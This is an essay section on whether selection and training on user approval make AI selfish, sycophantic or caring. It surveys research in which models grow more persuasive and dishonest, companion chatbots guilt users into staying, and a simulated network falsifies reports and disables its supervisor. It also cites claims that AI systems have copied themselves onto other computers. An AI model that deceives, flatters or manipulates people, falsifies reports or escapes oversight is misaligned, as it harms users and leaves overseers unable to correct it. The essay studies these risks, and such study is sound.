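Competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete on their safety records because passengers want safe flights, and regulators investigate every accident. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. But they don't think either problem would make AI selfish.

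Boudry and Friederich address the objection that a clever AI might realize what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. They answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the objection doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to produce selfishness, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many versions without their designers ever responding effectively.

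That seems unlikely for open defiance, which developers look for and dislike. It is much easier to imagine for a fault that customers enjoy. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and the result depends on what the breeders want. This is a serious problem for AI that is supposed to care about society, because the people who select its traits may not consult others it affects, just as people who breed guard dogs don't.

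### The dispute over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by two evolutionary biologists and a robotics expert (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The paper warns that ecosystem scenarios could become a new major transition in evolution, a rare change on the scale of the origin of complex cells, and that AI could replace or dominate humans as a result.

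Both kinds of selection already exist in software. In the simulated world Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved there without anyone asking for them. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents by picking one from its archive, having a language model write a new version, and testing that version on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors think such techniques are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a case of breeding, because humans chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

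The PNAS paper has a good argument against the comparison with dogs. Farmers selected animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape their control. If people's control over AI's reproduction is imperfect, selection will strongly favor whatever gets around it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

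Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so it would be easy to control whatever its motives. An agent that can write code and send email would be harder to control, and its ability makes any bad motive more dangerous, wherever the motive came from.

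They also disagree about what happens when there are many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. Even if the developer selected it for docility, other people may select it for keeping users engaged or evading filters. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers and dog owners also selected for different things, which produced many kinds of dog rather than one dangerous kind. He says that if someone breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from human greed, as with cigarettes, and calling the AI selfish explains nothing.

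He may be right about the word, but the cigarette example supports his opponents. Smokers get just as ill whether we blame the tobacco plant or the tobacco company. Similarly, if buyers and sellers together select AI that harms people, the harm is just as real even if somebody was in control at every step.

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism together with a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behavior, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have broken into other computers to make unauthorized copies. They accept that evolution did not cause this, but think such copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the stakes are so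 high, they want regulation before the danger is certain.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry notes that breeders judged animals by appearance and behavior for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. He also objects to a precautionary principle that counts a technology's risks but not its benefits. In his view, fear of nuclear energy led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution.

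Boudry's most interesting argument is that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it does. A moth whose wings mislead predators has such a stake, even though it doesn't intend to deceive them, because its genes spread if the trick works. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems trying to survive.

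This point is fair for a lie told in one conversation but less convincing for a habit that appears in millions of them. If a tendency to flatter keeps customers subscribed, the company has a reason to keep that model running and to use the same training procedures for its successor. The model doesn't have to understand this any more than the moth does. The outcome depends on whether the habit does keep customers and whether developers let it pass to the next version.

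The two sides are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Boudry supports banning the release of AI agents that copy themselves, and expects some to get loose eventually. His opponents don't claim that today's commercial models already evolve in the wild. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators have no measurable way to tell when AI has gone from being bred to evolving in the wild. Until that happens, the traits of AI will depend mainly on what its breeders reward.

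### Models without interests of their own

Another reason to doubt that today's models are selfish is that they aren't living organisms. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to an organism's need to keep working to stay alive. A dislike of bitter tastes, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that could poison it. On this account, all of an organism's goals grew out of the need to survive and reproduce.

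A language model doesn't have to find food or avoid predators. Heylighen argues that its goals come from the user's prompt and that it has no drive of its own to survive, compete or dominate. But it has absorbed many human values from its training text. He thinks the real task is to make sure models apply those values intelligently.

If Heylighen is right that these systems have no drives of their own, there is less reason to worry that they will be selfish, but they also have no drive to care about others. They may have learned from human writing how a considerate person behaves, but they will use that knowledge to serve whoever is typing. Agentic systems that pursue long tasks may fit his description less well, though even they usually start from someone's instructions.

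Selecting language models for usefulness should make them submissive rather than domineering. Boudry thinks this has already happened. Companies, regulators and consumers all want AI that is obedient and helpful, and he says the resulting systems can be annoyingly cautious and sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Hendrycks, who disagrees with Boudry about almost everything else, also predicted sycophancy, because people who try to reward an AI for being right end up rewarding it for saying what they believe is right.

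### Two ways in which approval changes models

User approval can change AI in two ways. A developer can train a model on people's reactions, adjusting its weights so that it produces more of the responses they liked. This requires only one model and can happen before the model has any customers. The other way is selection among models, in which customers choose between finished models, and the popular ones stay in use and get successors while the others disappear.

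In the Price equation, training on approval falls under the term for how a version differs from its successor, while customers' choices between finished models fall under the covariance term.

In a real market, training on approval and selection by customers reinforce each other. Companies train models on approval because they expect customers to choose the resulting models, and they may test several versions on users before deciding which to release. But the evidence for each process is different, and most experiments concern training.

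### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from winning customers, voters and readers. They used two open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, with about eight billion weights each. In the sales task, a model read the description of a real electronic product and wrote two sales pitches. Another language model played twenty customers with different personalities, who each said which pitch they preferred. The researchers then trained the first model only on the pitch that most customers chose and the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

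The election task used biographies of real candidates, and the social media task used news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. After training, the models competed against their original versions, and a separate language model checked their messages for falsehoods and other problems. The table shows the results of training with comments. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

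| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Type of falsehood | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
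| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In most cases the models became more persuasive and less honest. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Posts that encouraged harmful behavior also increased. Populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign messages and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. All this happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

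The increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Llama's misrepresentation of products rose by 14%, which is about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The paper's abstract pairs this 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percentage points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The abstract's election figures come from two different models, combining Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation and populism.

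Success and dishonesty also did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became 40% more likely to misrepresent the product but hardly any better at selling it. Llama's social media posts came to attract more readers while containing less disinformation. They had started with far more disinformation than Qwen's, which may have left more room for it to fall.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell when a claim was false and could judge a pitch only by how attractive it sounded. In the simulated arithmetic market, accuracy improved when errors brought fines, and honesty might have improved here too if customers had received the product and could return it. The experiment therefore shows how training behaves where buyers can't check claims, which is often the case with news and election promises.

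Real people responded much as the simulated ones did. When El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, they chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that training made the descriptions more appealing, though we can't tell from it whether the false claims were the reason.

The only step in this experiment that resembles selection acted on pitches rather than models. Each model went through its training data once, and no lineage displaced another. But a company whose pitches win 56% of the time has reason to keep the trained model, and its rivals have reason to train theirs too.

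### When the user has wronged someone

Sycophantic advice is a better test of whether care extends beyond the user than a misleading advertisement, which harms the person who believes it, because sycophantic advice can please the user and harm somebody else. Suppose a man has read his sister's diary and asks an assistant whether he was wrong. If it tells him that he was only worried about her, he may feel understood and come back the next day. His sister doesn't get an apology, and like the patients at the clinic, she has no say in the choice of assistant.

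*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Some participants got a sycophantic model and others a non-sycophantic one.

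People who received sycophantic advice about a conflict were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair it. They also rated the advice higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects were not limited to vulnerable or inexperienced users.

An exploratory analysis suggests one reason. The sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Leaving the sister out may have been enough, without arguing that she was in the wrong.

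In these experiments, the same behavior that made people less willing to make amends also made them more willing to return. Selection would need such a difference in willingness to return, but the experiments themselves involved no selection, because the researchers decided who used which model. Suppose two assistants start with equal numbers of users, and each month the plain-spoken one keeps 80% of its users and the flattering one keeps 84%. If neither gains new users, the flattering assistant will have 64% of the remaining users after a year.

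Those percentages are invented, and the real effect could be smaller. Saying you would use an assistant again is easier than paying for it, and people also choose assistants by price and ability. Some may leave once flattering advice has caused them enough trouble, but this depends on their noticing the harm. Someone who never apologizes may never learn what that did to a friendship, and the friend, who often knows, doesn't choose the user's assistant.

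Training on approval can produce such a model by accident, as OpenAI found in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests with a small number of users had looked good, and the company released the update even though some of its own testers had felt that something was slightly off.

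Boudry and Friederich could fairly call this domestication, since the developers, like breeders, saw a trait they disliked and removed it. However, they noticed it because the flattery was ridiculous and users posted examples online. If the update had flattered people only a little more than the previous version, the same ratings and user tests would have favored it, and there might have been no public complaint to weigh against those results.

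### Chatbots that people miss

Companies sell apparent care most directly in companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. A companion that asks about your day and remembers your mother's illness may do you good, and many users say it does. But the companies earn money when users keep talking, including when a friend who cared about them would want them to stop.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 1,200 occasions on which users of popular companion apps said goodbye. In about four in ten, the chatbot's reply made it harder to leave, for example by appealing to guilt or hinting that it had more to tell. In experiments, the most effective of these replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment.

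This behavior looks like care but works against the person receiving it. The study shows that it increases use, so companies that select for use will tend to keep it, wherever it came from. That tendency has a limit, because the tactics also annoyed people, and someone annoyed enough will delete the app. The study doesn't show how the apps acquired the behavior. Their developers might have trained them to keep people talking or written it into their instructions, or the underlying models might have picked it up from the many stories in which lovers beg each other to stay.

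The clearest case of users protecting a particular model is again GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. This is plainly selection among models, since copies of GPT-4o kept running because people were attached to it. Two years earlier, Hendrycks had predicted that people would be outraged when somebody proposed to destroy charming AIs.

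Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI retired it there in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. So the company was still in control, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, and a small group of devoted users could only delay its decision. The protests also affected GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5. A week after releasing it, OpenAI announced that it was making the model warmer and friendlier because users had found it too formal. The company said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

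## Evolving care compared with training it or building it in

OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier by adjusting the model itself, rather than waiting for a friendlier lineage to win its customers. A developer who wants AI to care about people could likewise train a model on examples and feedback, or hardwire care by specifying the motive or rule directly. Both methods are quicker than evolution, so evolution is worth using only if it has some other advantage.

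| | Evolving care | Training it | Hardwiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the recipient | Indirect, because care goes to whoever is linked to copying | Developers choose the lessons, but the model may learn something else | Developers name the recipient, if they can define it |
| Cost | High, because every variant needs a trial | Moderate | Cheap to run, but somebody has to work out the rule |
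| Inspection | Possible for a few evolved weights, hard for a whole network | Behavior is easy to test, motives are hard to find | The rule is readable, but its gaps may not be obvious |
| Durability | Lasts while selection favors it | Later training can erode it | Lasts until something edits it, even if the rule is wrong |

Many projects combine these routes. Wang and colleagues, for example, evolved what their agents found rewarding and left the behavior to training.

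### The case against an evolutionary search

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom grants that evolution has produced creatures with human values at least once, but he objects that a search keeps whatever meets its formal criterion, which may not be what the searchers had in mind. He describes an evolutionary algorithm that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a capacitor, which seemed indispensable. The winning design used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, so it met the criterion in that laboratory but would have been useless almost anywhere else.

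Selection could produce systems that meet its criterion without caring in the way people want, unless the criterion includes everything people want from a caring system. But the search was supposed to avoid the need to write that down, and anyone who could write it down could train a system on it instead. Bostrom also raises the moral concern that a search for human-like minds might create a great many that can suffer, and discard nearly all of them.

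Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has three further objections to evolving social instincts in a simulated world. One is that social species turn out very differently from one another. Chimpanzees and wolves live in groups, as humans and bonobos do, but are much quicker to attack. Byrnes suspects that small differences in who holds power over whom decide the outcome, so a designer would struggle to steer it. Choi and Bowles's simulation could flip between peace and war with no change in its settings, which suggests he is right to worry.

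His next objection is that agents that evolve among other agents will acquire instincts about those agents, whereas people want them to have instincts about people. This is a serious problem for the experiments so far, in which agents fed their own offspring and robots shared food with their clones. Finally, human social instincts include jealousy, spite and a desire for revenge, so even a perfect rerun of human evolution would produce something that nobody should want to make very powerful.

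Another problem is the amount of computation that selection needs. Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, assuming two per second. Evolution revises the genome once in that time. A search over motives works the same way, because each candidate motive needs a full training run before it can be scored. A modest search with 30 candidates per generation and 100 generations would take 3,000 training runs. This is feasible for agents on a grid but not for a leading language model. Qiu and colleagues' method avoids this problem, but it is closer to training than to evolution.

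Some critics of the online plan to grow a care drive ask why anyone would select for care indirectly. Wade got cannibal beetles because he selected for small populations. If he had wanted beetles that laid fewer eggs, he could have selected for that directly. Likewise, a developer can reward an AI for caring behavior instead of for how long a simulated baby survives.

This is a good argument against using survival time as the target, but a trainer's ratings are a proxy too, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. Evolved systems have the same problem, usually worse. So if the aim is to produce a caring system for people to use, the critics seem right that training is the better starting point.

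### Evolution as a source of designs

The plan's defenders instead aim to find a drive they can study and rebuild. This works only if the drive is compact enough to find and copy.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal that evolution equipped the brain with many specific cost functions. A cost function measures how badly a learner is doing, and the learner improves by reducing it. On this view, a mother's brain comes with some of these measures built in, and her cortex learns the skills of parenting by reducing them. Byrnes similarly divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing little, and a steering subsystem, which supplies the innate drives. If Byrnes is right, anyone who wants to copy parental care can ignore most of the brain and look for a fairly small set of signals.

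Byrnes would look for such drives in humans. We have much more experience with human motives than with whatever drives an evolved agent, but artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. Byrnes agrees that evolving a drive in order to study it would be better than evolving one and simply using it. The proposer accepts that the plan would be a dead end if only dangerously capable agents could have a drive worth studying.

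Language models make part of the search unnecessary because their training text includes many descriptions of parents, nurses and friends. A developer can tell a model in one sentence to love all humans as parents love their children. The model will already have learned roughly what that involves, including things that no simulated mother could discover on a grid. A search would then only need to find what makes the model act on this knowledge.

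Getting a system to keep caring is still the hard part. Chassang's farming agents understood their written rule about sharing with humans, but selection and revision wore it away. Knowledge of care also helps someone who trains a model as much as someone who evolves one, so it doesn't favor evolution.

### Building in human social drives

Byrnes would prefer to work out how human social instincts function, remove the bad ones and install the rest. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* applies this to a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does. Nobody would choose this AI's goals directly, so confidence in it would come from knowing which drives produced them. Byrnes thinks the circuits for compassion and for enjoying an enemy's pain are probably separate, which would let designers strengthen compassion and leave out the other. He expects side effects, though, and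 other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

He also explains why a kind upbringing would not be enough. Some people who raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with love and patience have lost limbs when the animals attacked them. A child responds to loving parents because it has drives that make their love matter, and a machine has no such drives unless somebody or something puts them there.

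A later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, names two drives worth copying. With "Sympathy Reward", a system gets reward when it believes someone it regards as a friend is feeling good. This comes close to a care drive as defined here, but on its own it might lead a very capable system to strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into their veins. Byrnes would therefore add "Approval Reward", which a system gets when it believes others think well of it. He argues that in people this grows into pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what others want, which restrains the urge to make them happy by force.

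Hardwiring either drive doesn't guarantee control over who benefits, because the drive could attach to the wrong recipients. People respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and these cues usually pick out other people. A machine that responded to slightly different cues might be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

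Byrnes is also unsure whether approval would still restrain a system that nobody could catch. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A system far more capable than people could be certain that no one would ever find out. But he notes that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a favorite cartoon character, who can't catch them. The payoff test could in principle distinguish the two possibilities, but only if the system believed it was unobserved.

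### Care in a world small enough to check

Balogh hardwires some parts of care and trains others, in a simulated world small enough for him to check every situation. He starts from his theorem that harm to others does not affect a learner if its objective and inputs both leave that harm out. In the simulation, such a learner left thirsty people waiting, although it wasn't hostile.

Balogh concludes that care has to come from outside the learner's own objective. The theorem implies that an AI pursuing a reward unrelated to people won't come to care about them just by getting better at pursuing it. Evolution can still supply a signal from outside the learner's objective when a recipient's condition affects how much the carer is copied, as an infant's survival does for its parent. The theorem also leaves open whether richer training can produce care.

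In the main simulation, people get thirsty and ask for water, and the "child" network has two steps to respond. It can give somebody water, do a task of its own for reward, or do a faster version of the task that uses up the time. The water is sometimes poisoned, and replacing it takes one step. Three components govern what the child does:

- **A fixed vocabulary of harm.** Poisoning someone scores 0, failing to serve a request in time scores 0.2, and anything harmless scores 1. People choose these grades in advance and the child can't change them.
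- **A learned measure of acceptability.** This rates each action by the worst harm that the child may have to accept later if it takes that action now. A "mother" network teaches the ratings and then leaves.
- **A veto.** The child may take only actions that rate at least 0.5. If there are none, it must take one of the least harmful. Among the permitted actions, it does whatever earns it the most.

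Suppose the water is poisoned and the child has two steps left. Doing its own task would harm nobody yet, but on the next step it could only poison the person or let the request lapse. So the task rates 0.2, replacing the water rates 1, and the veto leaves replacing the water as the only option.

A large enough reward would outweigh a penalty for harm, though a penalty is a more obvious design than a veto. Serving a request earns the child a token of thanks worth 3, so with a penalty of $c$ for harm, harm becomes worthwhile once the reward for the child's own task exceeds $3 + c$. A penalty of 1,000 fails when that reward exceeds 1,003. The veto removes the harmful action before the child compares rewards, so no reward can make the child choose it.

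Balogh then tested whether the child's judgment would survive further learning. He added a second world, in which the child answers people's requests and one word does harm. He then trained the networks on a new task that pushed their internal representations of harmful and harmless speech closer together. After each proposed learning step, a protective rule checked whether the network could still make every required judgment by a safe margin. If it couldn't, the rule tried a smaller step or rejected the change. In one run, the rule rejected 72 of 120 steps completely.

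With this protection, the networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word, and they caused no avoidable harm in those or in the 216 water-world episodes. Without it, one network permitted 18 harmful utterances, and the other two sometimes forbade every action, including helpful ones. An unrestricted policy earned about three times as much reward for itself as the protected networks did. If systems were copied based on reward, selection would favor removing the veto.

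These results are very good, but the problem is very small. The 486 episodes cover 162 starting situations, each tried with three networks, and no episode lasts more than two actions. Balogh supplied the harm grades, the model of what each action leads to, and a description that sorts every possible action in the water world into 27 roles. The roles don't depend on people's names, so judgments learned with two people carry over to any number, as long as only one person is asking.

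When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the guarantee failed. With clean water and two steps left, the child can serve both people only if it starts immediately, but the old description included only one of them and classed a step of the child's own task as harmless. Limiting the supply of water caused similar errors. A system that cared about society would have to deal with both competing needs and scarce resources.

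In another test, the child gained an action that falsified reports about the people it was supposed to help. A child whose measure learned from those reports took this action almost constantly. Its reported harm was zero, but its real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. A child whose measure learned from people's actual condition didn't use the action to hide harm. Developers of real AI systems, however, may have mostly reports, such as ratings and complaints, to work with.

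The other test looked inside a trained measure that seemed to ignore irrelevant details, such as which channel a request came through. Its decisions never changed when Balogh altered those details, but its internal weights still depended on them. After he randomly disturbed the weights, the same alterations could change its ratings by 0.57 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The alterations had no effect on a network built never to receive those details. Testing behavior had not revealed the trained measure's weakness, which is one reason trained care is hard to inspect.

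### Conduct that selection instils and training erodes

Balogh's guarantee depends on knowing in advance which actions are harmful. Brennan and colleagues study agents that have to learn which actions are harmful from what their environment rewards, looking at the agents' conduct and not their motives. In each situation, a copy of the agent either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. All copies face the same conditions, and only those that chose the rewarded action reproduce, each leaving $m$ copies.

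In their bet-hedging example, with the task rewarded in 80% of generations and good conduct in the rest, a lineage in which a share $f$ of copies pursue the task grows by a factor of $mf$ in the first kind of generation and $m(1-f)$ in the second. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm,

$$\log m + 0.8\log f + 0.2\log(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.8/f = 0.2/(1-f)$, so the best share is $f = 0.8$. A lineage with that share outgrows one in which 99% of copies pursue the task. Over ten generations, eight that reward the task and two that reward conduct, the two lineages grow by factors of $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$ and $0.99^8 \times 0.01^2$, each multiplied by $m^{10}$. The first ends up about 73 times as large because the second loses 99% of its copies each time the environment rewards conduct.

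The same formula covers rules that people never want broken. If the environment never rewards the task in some situation, the best share of copies pursuing it there is zero. Agents can learn the right share by counting what earned rewards in each situation. Selection can also reach it without any learning if a population contains many lineages with different fixed shares, because the lineages that best fit the environment grow fastest. Under suitable starting conditions, the population's average share changes exactly as a learner's would. When people supply the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call the process socialization.

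The researchers acknowledge that people may reward the wrong things. But even if people reward the right things and the agent learns to follow a rule, how long will it keep following that rule if developers then train it on tasks that an automatic grader scores only for completion?

Take a learner that starts out undecided and then meets a situation $n$ times, in $k$ of which the task was rewarded. It pursues the task with probability

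$$\frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

After 100 occasions on which people rewarded only good conduct, the system breaks the rule with probability 1/102, or about 1%. Every later occasion in the task-only environment adds one to both $k$ and $n$. After 100 of these, the probability reaches one half, so undoing the training takes as many occasions as the training did. The first violation is likely to come much sooner. With one decision per occasion, a violation becomes more likely than not within 12 occasions. With 100 copies running at once, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks the rule on the first occasion, before the new training has had any effect.

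Longer socialization gives only limited protection. Raising it from 10 occasions to 1,000 makes a complete reversal take 100 times as long, but postpones the likely first violation only from 4 occasions to 37. Forgetting reduces this protection further. A learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result will prefer the task after at most seven task-only occasions, however long people spent teaching it.

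Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks. They gave the networks about 139 lessons per situation in the human environment, then switched to task-only training. A network that kept practicing on its whole history broke the rules 12% of the time after 21 task-only lessons per situation. Networks that learned only from the newest example broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four. So developers may be able to preserve trained behavior by continuing to train on earlier examples, although nobody has run this experiment on a language model.

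A network can keep its rules through later training and still break them when a task is valuable enough. A network trained by reinforcement learning, with its whole history available, kept the rules perfectly throughout the task-only phase. But when the researchers tested it before that phase with tasks twice as valuable as any it had met, it broke a rule 69% of the time.

### When a fixed prohibition does better

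A counting learner's probability of breaking a rule shrinks but never reaches zero. Over 139 occasions on which people never want the rule broken, an initially undecided learner breaks it 4.5 times on average and has only a 1 in 140 chance of never breaking it. The designer can start the learner with a strong bias, equivalent to about 10,000 imagined lessons, which cuts the expected violations to 0.014 per learner. If 100 such copies are running and a single violation would end the whole deployment, the deployment still has only a 25% chance of lasting through all 139 occasions, whereas with a hardwired prohibition it would always last.

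A prohibition therefore does better when designers are sure that an action is always wrong, especially when one violation would be a catastrophe. It does much worse when they are mistaken. Suppose people want the forbidden action on 5% of occasions, and a copy that refuses on any of those occasions leaves no successors. A lineage with the prohibition then survives for 20 occasions on average. A lineage that keeps learning can adapt, although one with a very strong initial bias may die out before it adapts.

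That penalty for refusing is harsh, and Brennan and colleagues show that permanent refusal can be the best policy if an agent that refuses still gets some copies. In ordinary life, prohibitions are hard to write because people find it hard to say in advance what is always wrong. They can easily defend a ban on deliberately poisoning people. But forbidding an assistant to hold more than one appointment, which would have protected the nineteen patients at the clinic, would also stop it from booking both a scan and the consultation to discuss it. Most of what people mean by care consists of judgments like this, so much of it would still have to be learned.

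### Systems that can change themselves

Both studies assume that the system can't tamper with its own safeguards. Hinton has argued that a caring AI would not want to, but at the Starmus festival he doubted whether its care would survive changes to its own code.

I think he was right to have doubts, because wanting to keep a motive doesn't guarantee keeping it. A system might damage its care by accident while improving something else, a risk mothers don't face because they can't rewrite their brains. If each revision had a one in a thousand chance of doing this damage, and nothing repaired it, the chance of care surviving 1,000 revisions would be about 37%.

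Balogh hasn't shown that his child network would choose to keep its veto. In a related test, he let the child switch off its mother during upbringing, and it preferred to do so unless caring was rewarded at least 82% as much as its own task. It could keep respecting the harm ratings while getting rid of the supervisor enforcing them. The child was following ratings unrelated to its own goals, not protecting someone it loved, so it had no reason of its own to keep the supervision. Hinton's argument therefore doesn't apply to it.

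Whichever route produces it, a true care drive has an advantage over a veto, because a system that wants people to do well has a reason to preserve that motive and to check its revisions carefully. Byrnes thinks self-modification could make early lessons last longer than they do in humans, because a young AI might lock in the desires it has at the time. That would be welcome only if those desires were right. Without such a lock, he expects an AI that keeps learning to settle into whatever suits its drives in the real world, much as grown children drop their parents' rules after moving to a distant city. Competition would also pressure developers to replace generous systems with ruthless ones, however the generosity arose.

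A system might also argue itself out of caring. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad suggest that an AI's values could change drastically in response to arguments that people's moral beliefs are unreliable because evolution shaped those beliefs for reproduction and not for truth. An AI with evolved care could apply an especially simple version to itself, since it would care about people only because caring had got its ancestors copied. But trained and hardwired systems could reason in an equally unflattering way that they care only because companies wanted subscribers. And parents who learn why evolution made them love their children seldom love them less, so the argument may have little force against a drive that was never a conclusion from evidence.

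### Whether a machine can be a mother, or should be

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that machines lack the biology of care. A mother's concern involves hormones, touch and a body that reacts to her baby's crying, and a computer has none of these. If care has to be felt in this way, engineers may never produce it, whether they try to evolve it, train it or build it in.

For safety, a lasting motive to improve people's condition might be enough, whether or not the system feels anything. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents had a simple motive of this kind without any hormones. But a mother's biology not only directs her care to the right infant, it is also mostly something she can't change. That limit may be the hardest part to replace in a system that can edit itself.

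Others accept that machines could care but think a mother is the wrong model. Byrnes asks why anyone would start with a parent and an infant rather than with someone helping a good friend. In his view, the innate part of infant care is a handful of simple preferences, such as liking to see a baby smile, and parents learn the rest from their culture. A superintelligent system that liked to see people smile could satisfy that preference in unpleasant ways. The plan's proposer replies that he means everything parents do until a child is about 25, including decisions that upset the child now for the sake of a better life later. This ideal is more attractive, but it strengthens Byrnes's point because so much of that care is learned.

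Friendship also has a weakness as a model, because friends usually have similar power and can walk away from each other, and neither would be true of people and a superintelligent AI. Parental care at least works when one side is helpless. But a friend is more likely than a parent to respect a decision despite disagreeing with it, which is close to what Fei-Fei Li wants when she asks for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

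Neither model works very well for strangers. A devoted mother might reserve twenty appointments for her sick child, and a good friend might help her do it. But the nurse who manages the clinic's waiting list has to be fair to patients she has never met, and she can't give any of them everything they want. She does this with some mixture of kindness, training and rules.
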